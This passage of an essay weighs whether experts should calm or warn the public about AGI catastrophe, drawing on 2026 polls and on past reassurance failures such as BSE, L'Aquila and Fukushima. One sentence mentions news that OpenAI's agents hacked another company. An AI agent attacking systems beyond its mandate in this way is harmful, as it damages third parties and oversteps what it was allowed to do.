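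When Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life in late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, 2 points lower than in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So whatever turned Americans against AI in the year to March 2026 affected their answers more than the most widely reported warnings in the field's history. But people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

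Pollsters did ask about extinction that month, mostly for the first time in those words. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. SmarterArticles compares Politico's 63% with the 53% from October 2025 and concludes that belief "rose on cue", but those two polls asked different questions. Ruth, the imaginary researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, might call that a moderate risk without ever saying that catastrophe was likely.

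YouGov's results are the best evidence that worry did grow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also rose in Britain in the week of the warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups have lived through the same three years of warnings. Party politics probably explains much of the gap, since President Trump dismisses the danger.

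Most people wanted moderate measures. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a late September poll of 2,140 adults in which about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, not stop it. Many people supported restraint before September too. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice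 of questions deserves some caution.

Whether public support for regulation does harm depends on how good the regulation is, though a company may regard any such support as harmful. People can't judge the regulation well if experts have hidden the risk from them.

The warnings also did not destroy much trust, because there was little to lose. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26% called the warnings marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Before September, Gallup (2026) had found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

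There is less evidence about what people did. SmarterArticles says that "nothing happened", and points to a march in London that drew about 300 people and a Gallup list of national worries that left AI out. The march took place in February and Gallup's survey in March, so neither can show how people responded to warnings in September. Investors could have rushed to pull out their money, but in October they were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic.

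None of this was a controlled experiment. In the same weeks, news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and candidates were arguing about data centres before the midterm elections. Both would tend to raise worry, so it is more striking that the change was small. A slower effect could still appear, since people sometimes take months to absorb an idea.

### Distress, fatalism and violence

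A poll showing that most people are calm can miss a distressed minority. If a warning left one listener in a hundred unable to sleep, national figures would hardly change, though it would matter a great deal to those people. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about extinction did not measure anxiety.

Climate change is a rough comparison, since it is also a slow threat that individuals cannot escape. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried, more than 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. The survey cannot show how much of this came from the climate itself and how much from the way people talk about it. Those who thought their governments were failing to respond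 tended to be more distressed. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that official calm would have comforted them.

So the worry about distress is worth taking seriously, though fatalism is probably the more common problem. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." That is one anecdote, but it fits Jain's poll, in which a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and still did not rank AI among their main concerns. Those voters may feel helpless, but they may also only half believe what they tell pollsters, or have more immediate worries, such as rent.

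Psychologists have studied frightening messages in other fields, mostly health. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues covering more than 27,000 people, found that such messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, a modest effect. It found no conditions in which they reliably backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Such advice is harder to give about superintelligence than about a disease with a vaccine, because no ordinary person can avoid superintelligence alone. But experts can and should at least name the decisions still open to governments and companies, because a listener who hears only "we may all die" can't act on the warning.

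People at AI companies have faced threats and at least one attack. In November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an apparent threat from someone who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors said the 20-year-old man they charged had been carrying writings about the danger of AI to humanity.

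Writings like that show what was on a person's mind, but not what he would have done if he had never heard of AI. Two incidents are also too few to show whether warnings make violence more common. Still, the possibility is serious enough to affect how people speak about the risk. A researcher can say that a company is taking an unacceptable risk without calling its staff murderers, and can add that violence is wrong and would not make anyone safer. Keeping the risk secret would be a much blunter precaution, because it would also keep the information from the millions of people who would never hurt anybody.

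### The attention hazard

A warning can also lead others to pursue the harmful idea it draws attention to, even if the idea was never secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). In 1999 the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

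The fear about AGI is that a government or company will hear that the technology could give its owner enormous power and ignore the rest of the warning. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this idea to the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini argue that merely believing AGI will transform society creates pressure to move first. The belief may then seem to be confirmed, because everyone who holds it is hurrying.

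The early history of the AI companies is the best evidence that this has happened. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had already written about the dangers of superintelligence, and later called AI his "number 1 risk" for the century. He and Demis Hassabis found their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, had helped to set up. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Researchers who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

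Altman was partly teasing, and he had an interest in presenting his company's work as the natural result of its critics' ideas. But the pattern is real, since three of the leading developers were influenced partly by people who took the danger seriously and decided they had better build the technology themselves.

It is much less clear that AI would have advanced slowly without the warnings. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs, and large companies were soon bidding to hire the three men. Facebook set up its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear of superintelligence is misplaced. ChatGPT later attracted far more money than any essay about extinction had. The technology attracted these companies because it worked. Warnings probably affected who entered the race, and when, more than whether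 there was a race.

The history of nuclear weapons provides evidence on both sides. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme, and Germany never came close to a bomb. But silence can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to begin work on a bomb.

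Warnings can also prompt restraint. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited it when he proposed steps towards the global governance of AI, according to Fisher and Severini. Trump's response in September 2026 was closer to what the attention hazard predicts. Asked about extinction, he said he was concerned only about failing to "win AI", according to SmarterArticles. But he had long wanted to win, so the warnings can hardly have given him the idea. By contrast, 73% of Americans in a Reuters poll said that developing AI safely mattered more than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% put the lead first.

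The attention hazard is a better argument for silence than the fear of panic, but it applies to promotion at least as much as to warning. A government deciding whether to race learns more from "we know how to build AGI" than from "AGI might kill us", because the first claim implies that the prize is real and close. Anyone who asks safety researchers to be quiet for this reason should ask the same of companies that tell investors about superintelligence and officials who say the country must win the race to build it. If only the warnings stopped, the public would still hear the claims that encourage a race.

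The argument has also weakened over time. In 2010, when few investors had heard of AGI, one persuasive speech could have made a difference. Now the richest companies in the world are trying to build it and their governments know that, so a potential competitor would learn almost nothing from another interview about the danger. Specific technical details can still do harm, so a researcher who finds a cheap way to make an AI system attack power grids has good reason to tell the people who can fix the problem before telling a newspaper.

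### Does admitting uncertainty cost experts trust?

Much about AI risk is unknown, and some experts fear that the public would trust them less if they said so. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty about a figure reduces trust. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, either alone or with a statement that it was uncertain. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said only in words that the true figure might be higher or lower.

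People noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Most of the drop came from verbal statements such as "it could be higher or lower", which leave readers to imagine how wrong the figure might be. Numerical ranges, which show how wrong it might be, lowered trust very little.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), by John Kerr and colleagues, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits and gaps in the evidence. British readers trusted the balanced messages as much as the persuasive ones on Covid-19 vaccines, and more on nuclear power. People who started out neutral or hostile trusted the balanced messages more on both subjects. But the persuasive message on nuclear power won more support for the technology, even though readers trusted the message less.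 Someone who only wants immediate agreement may therefore do better by leaving out the doubts.

That advantage may not last once the facts change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed people either a confident or an openly uncertain announcement about a vaccine, then gave them conflicting information (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Trust fell further among those who had read the confident version. AI forecasts change often enough for this to matter. An expert who said in 2016 that superhuman machines were probably impossible now has more to explain than one who said nobody knew.

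Uncertainty is much easier to disclose about an unemployment figure than about AI risk, because statisticians can calculate the figure's range from data. Researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe vary widely because the researchers disagree, not because of measurement error. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed earlier experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) and found that readers generally responded well to error ranges, but disagreement among experts tended to lower readers' trust. Candour may therefore reduce trust in AI experts more than van der Bles and colleagues found in their work. Experts can hardly prevent this by keeping quiet about the disagreement, because Huang and Hubinger are contradicting each other in the news.

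In the experiments, vague phrases like "The risk is very uncertain" did the most damage, so Ruth would probably do better to say, "My own estimate is 10%. Half of my colleagues would put it at 5% or less, and a few would put it above 50%."

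## What happened when experts calmed the public about other dangers?

The experiments on trust put nobody in danger, but courts and public inquiries provide evidence about reassurance when lives were at stake. They examined what officials knew about a cattle disease, an earthquake and a nuclear power station when those officials told people not to worry. Most of the officials sincerely thought the danger was small, but they were wrong to tell the public there was none.

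### "Mad cow disease"

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease that had been in Britain for over two centuries, apparently without harming anyone who ate the sheep, so many scientists expected BSE to be harmless to people too. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. The working party added that if this was wrong, the implications "would be extremely serious".

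The government acted on that second sentence in November 1989, when it banned the use in human food of cattle brains, spinal cords and other organs likely to carry the infection. But ministers and officials said much less about it in public. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a similar disease, which weakened the comparison with scrapie, a disease cats were not known to catch. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat British beef safely. Acheson's assurance depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs, but in 1995 inspectors found that some were leaving pieces of spinal cord in carcasses.

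On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a fatal new brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), and that BSE was the most likely cause. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain* that there might eventually be anywhere from 63 to 136,000 cases. The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) has counted 178 deaths from vCJD in the UK, so some of the fears were far too high.

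The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to people was remote. But the government had been preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction", and the inquiry judged its campaign of reassurance a mistake. Officials did not conceal the growing evidence that BSE was unlike scrapie, but they never told the public that transmission to humans now seemed more likely. Some of their statements also failed to explain that beef was safe only if everyone followed the precautions. People therefore concluded that BSE could not infect them, and felt betrayed in 1996.

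The reassurance may also have led to deaths, though nobody can say how many. The BSE Inquiry found that many people believed BSE was no threat to humans, and so were less rigorous in carrying out the measures meant to protect human health. A slaughterman who has heard that beef is safe whatever he does has little reason to be careful when removing a spinal cord. But some of the victims probably caught the disease before the 1989 ban, and franker statements after it could not have saved them.

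### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes began to shake L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy, in October 2008. There were 100 in March 2009 alone, according to *At Fault?*, a feature in the journal Nature (Hall, 2011). Such swarms rarely lead to anything worse. The engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues found that, in three other Italian areas, about 2% of medium-sized shocks in swarms were followed by a major earthquake within several days. Even so, the seismologist Thomas Jordan told Hall that such a shock can make a major earthquake 100 to 1,000 times more likely in the short term.

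A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was meanwhile making his own predictions from measurements of radon gas, a method that scientists do not accept. On 30 March officials banned him from making further public statements. The same day, a magnitude 4.1 shock frightened the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, responded by sending the national commission on major risks to L'Aquila. In a wiretapped phone call he described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public, according to Rosen (2014). The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reports that he told a regional official, Daniela Stati, that the message to get across was to "reassure the people".

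The commission met for an hour on 31 March. Enzo Boschi, then president of the national geophysics institute, said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded". The members hardly discussed the city's fragile buildings, although one of them, Franco Barberi, had compiled a 1999 survey that listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse. The draft minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano quotes, end with Stati thanking the experts for statements that allowed her to reassure the population.

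The public heard a much more comforting message than Boschi's. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said there was "no danger" and that scientists kept assuring him the tremors were favourable because they discharged energy. When the journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. The claim about energy was wrong, and two of the commission's scientists later told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with it. But the commission issued no formal statement, and nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake.

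Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, grew up in L'Aquila, where his father took the whole family outdoors whenever the ground shook. Late on 5 April, another strong tremor frightened Vittorini's wife and nine-year-old daughter. He persuaded them to stay in their flat because of the official assurances and the idea that each shock made a large one less likely. At 3:32 the next morning, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down the building and killed them both. The earthquake killed 309 people in all in and around the city.

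In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Thousands of scientists had protested that the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, told Hall he knew that earthquakes can't be predicted. He charged them with failing to assess the risk properly and to explain it. The trial judge thought the scientists had taken part uncritically in a "media operation", according to Physics World. Boschi later said that the meeting had been meant to calm the population, but that the scientists had not understood this at the time.

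The scientists won their appeal in 2014. Their lawyers had argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. The same judges cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which he did not have to serve. Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions in November 2015 (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015). *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017) explains that the supreme court considered the commission's work substantially correct and held De Bernardinis responsible for what he had told the public. Bertolaso, who had wanted the reassurance, was tried separately and acquitted.

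Civil courts have reached different conclusions about whether the reassurance led to any deaths. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* reports that one court ordered the government to compensate several families because of what De Bernardinis had said. But in July 2024 the relatives of seven dead students lost an appeal, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). The judges thought the students had made an "incautious" choice to stay indoors, as L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports. The answer may differ from one victim to another, and it is hard to know for the students because they did not survive, as Vittorini did, to explain their decision.

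### Japan's nuclear "safety myth"

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and cut off the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes. An independent Japanese investigation found that the underlying cause was a myth of absolute safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that the nuclear industry had created this myth to win over a public that associated nuclear power with nuclear bombs, and that companies and regulators then came to believe it themselves.

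Once a company has promised that its power station is perfectly safe, it cannot easily make it safer, because a higher sea wall or an evacuation drill suggests that the promise was untrue. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, admitted in October 2012 that it had worried that new protection against severe accidents would make people living nearby think its existing power stations were unsafe.

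In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could reach 15.7 metres, when the station was prepared for less than 6. The company asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. The 2011 tsunami was roughly as high as the engineers had calculated. Japanese courts later acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges did not think the estimate was reliable enough to require shutting the station down. But even with an unreliable estimate, the company could have taken lesser precautions, such as making its backup generators waterproof.

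The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power and so had no reason to exaggerate, reached a similar conclusion about the myth. It found that operators had assumed a major nuclear accident could not happen and that regulators had not challenged them (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was 'Simply Unthinkable', Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). About 180 experts from 42 countries contributed to the investigation (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*). The reassurance also failed to protect the industry, and by May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors.

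### Masks in 2020

American officials discouraged people from wearing masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly because hospitals were running out of them. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, but that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them.

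Many readers wondered why a mask would protect a nurse but not a passenger on a bus. Part of the answer is that nurses learn to fit their masks properly and spend all day close to sick people, but Adams did not explain this. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Why Telling People They Don't Need Masks Backfired* (March 2020) that officials should have explained the shortage and admitted that masks helped.

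On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings. Its stated reason, that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, was a good one. In June Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said that officials had also been concerned about the shortage. So the original advice was partly an honest judgement that changed with the evidence and partly an attempt to influence what people bought.

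The evidence in February 2020 did not justify saying flatly that masks were "not effective" or that they were effective. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a large trial in Bangladesh in which encouraging people to wear surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11%. A Cochrane review of many trials the following year was much less encouraging. Adams could have written, "Masks may give you some protection, but nurses need them more than you do and there aren't enough." Some people would still have bought masks, as some did after the tweet, but officials would have had less to take back in April.

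### The Large Hadron Collider

The best-known reassurance that proved correct came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in September 2008, some people feared that colliding protons could create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. In response, John Ellis and colleagues published their reasons for thinking the collider safe in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), where anyone who knew enough physics could check them.

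Their main argument was that equivalent collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, and some carry far more energy than the protons in any collider. The LHC was designed to make two protons collide head-on with a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray instead hits a particle that is almost at rest, so much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for creating new particles is about √(2E × mc²), where E is the cosmic ray's energy and mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about a billion electronvolts. A cosmic ray therefore needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the LHC.

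Cosmic rays that powerful are rare, but the Earth is large and 4.5 billion years old. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them had struck it, the equivalent of running the LHC's entire programme about 100,000 times. The Earth's survival is not conclusive evidence of safety by itself, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. But the same rays also strike the Sun and every other star, and astronomers can see that stars survive.

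Critics found a gap in this argument. The debris from a cosmic ray collision travels at nearly the speed of light, so a black hole made that way might pass through the Earth before it could grow. In the LHC, the two beams travel in opposite directions, so their motion largely cancels out. A black hole made there could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture it.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. Any black hole that could destroy the Earth before the Sun burned out would destroy these stars much sooner. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so black holes of that kind cannot be forming in them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that the black holes would last,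 although most physicists expect them to evaporate almost instantly. An earlier CERN study had relied on this evaporation, which nobody has observed. Publishing the reasoning had let critics find its weak points, which made the second version stronger.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a different problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the chance it gives for the disaster. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

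P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster given a mistake is one in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds one in a million to the overall risk, a thousand times the figure in the report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. One of their examples of expert error was Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers assumed that one form of lithium would not react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had expected.

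Their argument shows that nobody could honestly have claimed to know that the risk was one in a billion. It does not show that the LHC was dangerous, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and several independent arguments are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. CERN's reassurance was good because of the reasons it gave. The LHC has now been colliding protons for years without harm, but that is little evidence about a risk so small, because a machine with a one in a million chance of ending the world would almost certainly have run without harm too.

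### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Experts can also do harm by raising the alarm. In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that normally infects pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Tests suggested that around 200 other soldiers had caught it, but none of them died and nobody found it spreading beyond the base.

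Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied what happened next in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a report for the government. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter. Within days the health secretary, David Mathews, had turned this into a projection of a million American deaths in a note to the White House budget office. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

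The virus never came back. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, and it caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, in about one in every 100,000 of them. The government stopped the programme in December. Such a small risk would have been well worth taking in a pandemic, but without one the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh it.

Sencer never accepted that the vaccination program had been a mistake. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a fair defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker one of injecting people before anyone had found a second outbreak, since the government could have stored the vaccine and waited, as at least one of its advisers had suggested. Waiting was also risky, because flu can spread faster than doctors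 can vaccinate. But Neustadt and Fineberg found that officials had unnecessarily combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it, and had not planned for what might change their minds.

### What distinguishes the good reassurances?

In several of these cases, officials passed on the experts' advice but left out their doubts. Southwood's warning that he might be wrong did not reach people who saw Gummer with his burger. Boschi said that a large earthquake was possible, but nobody had yet prepared the minutes that recorded his remark. Mathews also left out doubt, but he overstated the danger by turning a possibility into a projection of a million deaths. Experts who give careful advice in private therefore cannot assume that the public will hear it. If the L'Aquila commission had published even half a page of its own, people could have compared it with the television interview.

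Independence from industry seems to matter less than one might expect, and it matters most when outsiders cannot check the reasoning. It would have helped in Japan, where the nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But the BSE Inquiry rejected the popular theory that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers at the expense of consumers, and the scientists in L'Aquila had nothing to sell. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's safety review worked at CERN. They were judging their employer's machine, which would have been alarming if they had asked people to take their word for it.

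These cases are also a biased sample, so they cannot show how often reassurance fails. Governments hold inquiries when reassurance fails, but hardly anyone investigates when officials say that something is safe and it is. Anyone who told people to ignore Giuliani's two false forecasts, for example, was right. By Grandori's figures, if officials had told people not to worry after each of 100 shocks like the ones in L'Aquila, a major earthquake would have followed only about two of them. But saying there was "no danger" would have been wrong all 100 times, because a 2% chance of a major earthquake is a danger whether or not one happens.

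### The official advice on reassurance

Phillips concluded that the government could earn trust only by being open, which meant admitting uncertainty, and that it should trust the public to respond rationally. He also wanted advisory committees to publish their reasoning. Public health bodies have drawn similar lessons. The World Health Organization's *Outbreak communication guidelines* (2005) advise officials to announce outbreaks early, and state that panic is "most rare when people have been candidly informed". The CDC's manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* warns against over-reassurance, on the grounds that people forgive an estimate that turns out too high more easily than one that turns out too low. The CDC had taught this for years before the mask advice of 2020, so good guidance does not guarantee that officials will follow it.

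Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, has probably written more about over-reassurance than anyone else. In *Crisis Communication* (2004), he and the psychiatrist Jody Lanard advise officials to put good news in a subordinate clause, as in "Although we have had no new cases this week, it is too soon to say that the outbreak is over." They also recommend acknowledging that experts disagree, giving people something to do, and not trying to reduce fear to zero. If Acheson had followed this advice, he might have said, "Although we think beef is safe, that depends on slaughterhouses removing certain organs, and we could be wrong."

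Some of this guidance is based more on experience, largely of failures, than on experiments. Sandman and Lanard's advice to "err on the alarming side" is the most questionable part. It would have helped in L'Aquila, where a night in the car was a minor inconvenience, but in 1976 the government erred on the alarming side and several hundred people became seriously ill. The safer rule is to give the best estimate, explain how uncertain it is, and tell people what they would have to do about it and what the downsides would be.

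### How AGI differs

None of these cases closely matches AGI. Grandori could count earlier earthquakes, and flu experts could look back at 1918. CERN could point to billions of years of natural collisions more violent than its own. AGI has no comparable record, in history or in nature. Anyone who says AGI is safe has to rely on theories about how future machines will behave, which are much less secure than the physics CERN used.

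Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's objection is therefore far more serious for AGI than for the LHC. Suppose Martin, the imaginary researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero, has an argument that it is one in a million. He admits a 10% chance that his argument is wrong, in which case he would accept the 5% median from the survey Kauk reported. His overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, or one in 200. He can still say that catastrophe is unlikely, but not that there is no realistic chance of it.

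The public is also in a different position with AGI. People in L'Aquila heard one official message and could act on it that night, by going to bed or by sleeping outdoors. People who worry about AGI hear Jensen Huang put the risk at 0% and Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10%, and they have no similar precaution to take. They can act mainly as voters, over months or years, so experts have more time to explain themselves than the flu experts had in 1976, and more time to correct an exaggerated warning. A mistaken reassurance might be harder to correct. Britain could hold an inquiry into BSE, which killed 178 people, and set up a new food safety agency afterwards, but nobody could do the same if AGI killed everyone.

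## May experts mislead the public to keep it calm?

The officials who reassured people about British beef and the L'Aquila tremors mostly believed what they said. Doctors, by contrast, used to deceive patients deliberately. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. According to Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, some feared the patients would kill themselves, although they had no good evidence for this. When other researchers repeated the survey in 1977, 97% preferred to tell patients.

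An AI researcher who is privately worried but tells the public not to worry behaves much like the doctors of 1961. Few people would defend those doctors now, but some philosophers think deceiving people for the general good can be right, at least in unusual circumstances.

### The case for secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that secrecy may make an act right that would otherwise be wrong. As a utilitarian, he believed that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, lying is wrong because of its effects, which include misleading somebody and making people trust each other less. A lie that did more good than harm, even after counting the loss of trust, would be right.

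Whether a lie does more good than harm may depend on how many other people lie. Similarly, it would be a disaster if everyone refused to have children, but a few people can stay celibate without doing any harm. Society can say so openly, because most people will want to marry anyway. It can't say the same about lying, since people refrain from lying largely because they think it is wrong. If everyone agreed that an occasional lie was fine, that belief would fade and lies would become common. So a useful lie may be right only while it stays secret. Sidgwick, who published this argument, concluded that utilitarians should also keep the doctrine itself fairly secret.

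Sidgwick thought such cases were very rare, because conscientious people could hardly ever be sure that their lie would do no harm on the whole, and hiding it would damage their own habit of telling the truth. He also observed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience rather than the good of the community. His observation is relevant when AI researchers say that frank talk would endanger their funding.

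The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suits a ruling elite that knows the real rules and teaches everyone else simpler ones. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They consider a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save four others. They say killing the patient would be right if it were certain to stay secret, though nobody should recommend it. They think this idea seems monstrous because such an act is right only in the rare case where perfect secrecy is possible. They also accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances, as their critic Brad Hooker acknowledges in *Publicity in morality* (2010).

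Someone could defend calming the public about AGI on utilitarian grounds. Suppose that Ruth, an imaginary researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She believes that public fear will delay a cancer treatment and cause 100,000 deaths, that nothing the public does could reduce the 10%, and that nobody will ever find out what she really thinks. If she is right about all this, a utilitarian should advise her to tell a journalist that there is no realistic chance of catastrophe.

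But she has little reason to believe any of it. Governments can regulate AI companies, and voters can influence governments. She can't predict how many lives would be saved or lost because of one interview. Her secret isn't safe either, because she has probably discussed her estimate with colleagues and may have given it in a survey. The surgeon has to fool one hospital for a few days, but a policy of calming the public would need thousands of researchers to keep the same secret for years.

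### Stephen John's case against honesty

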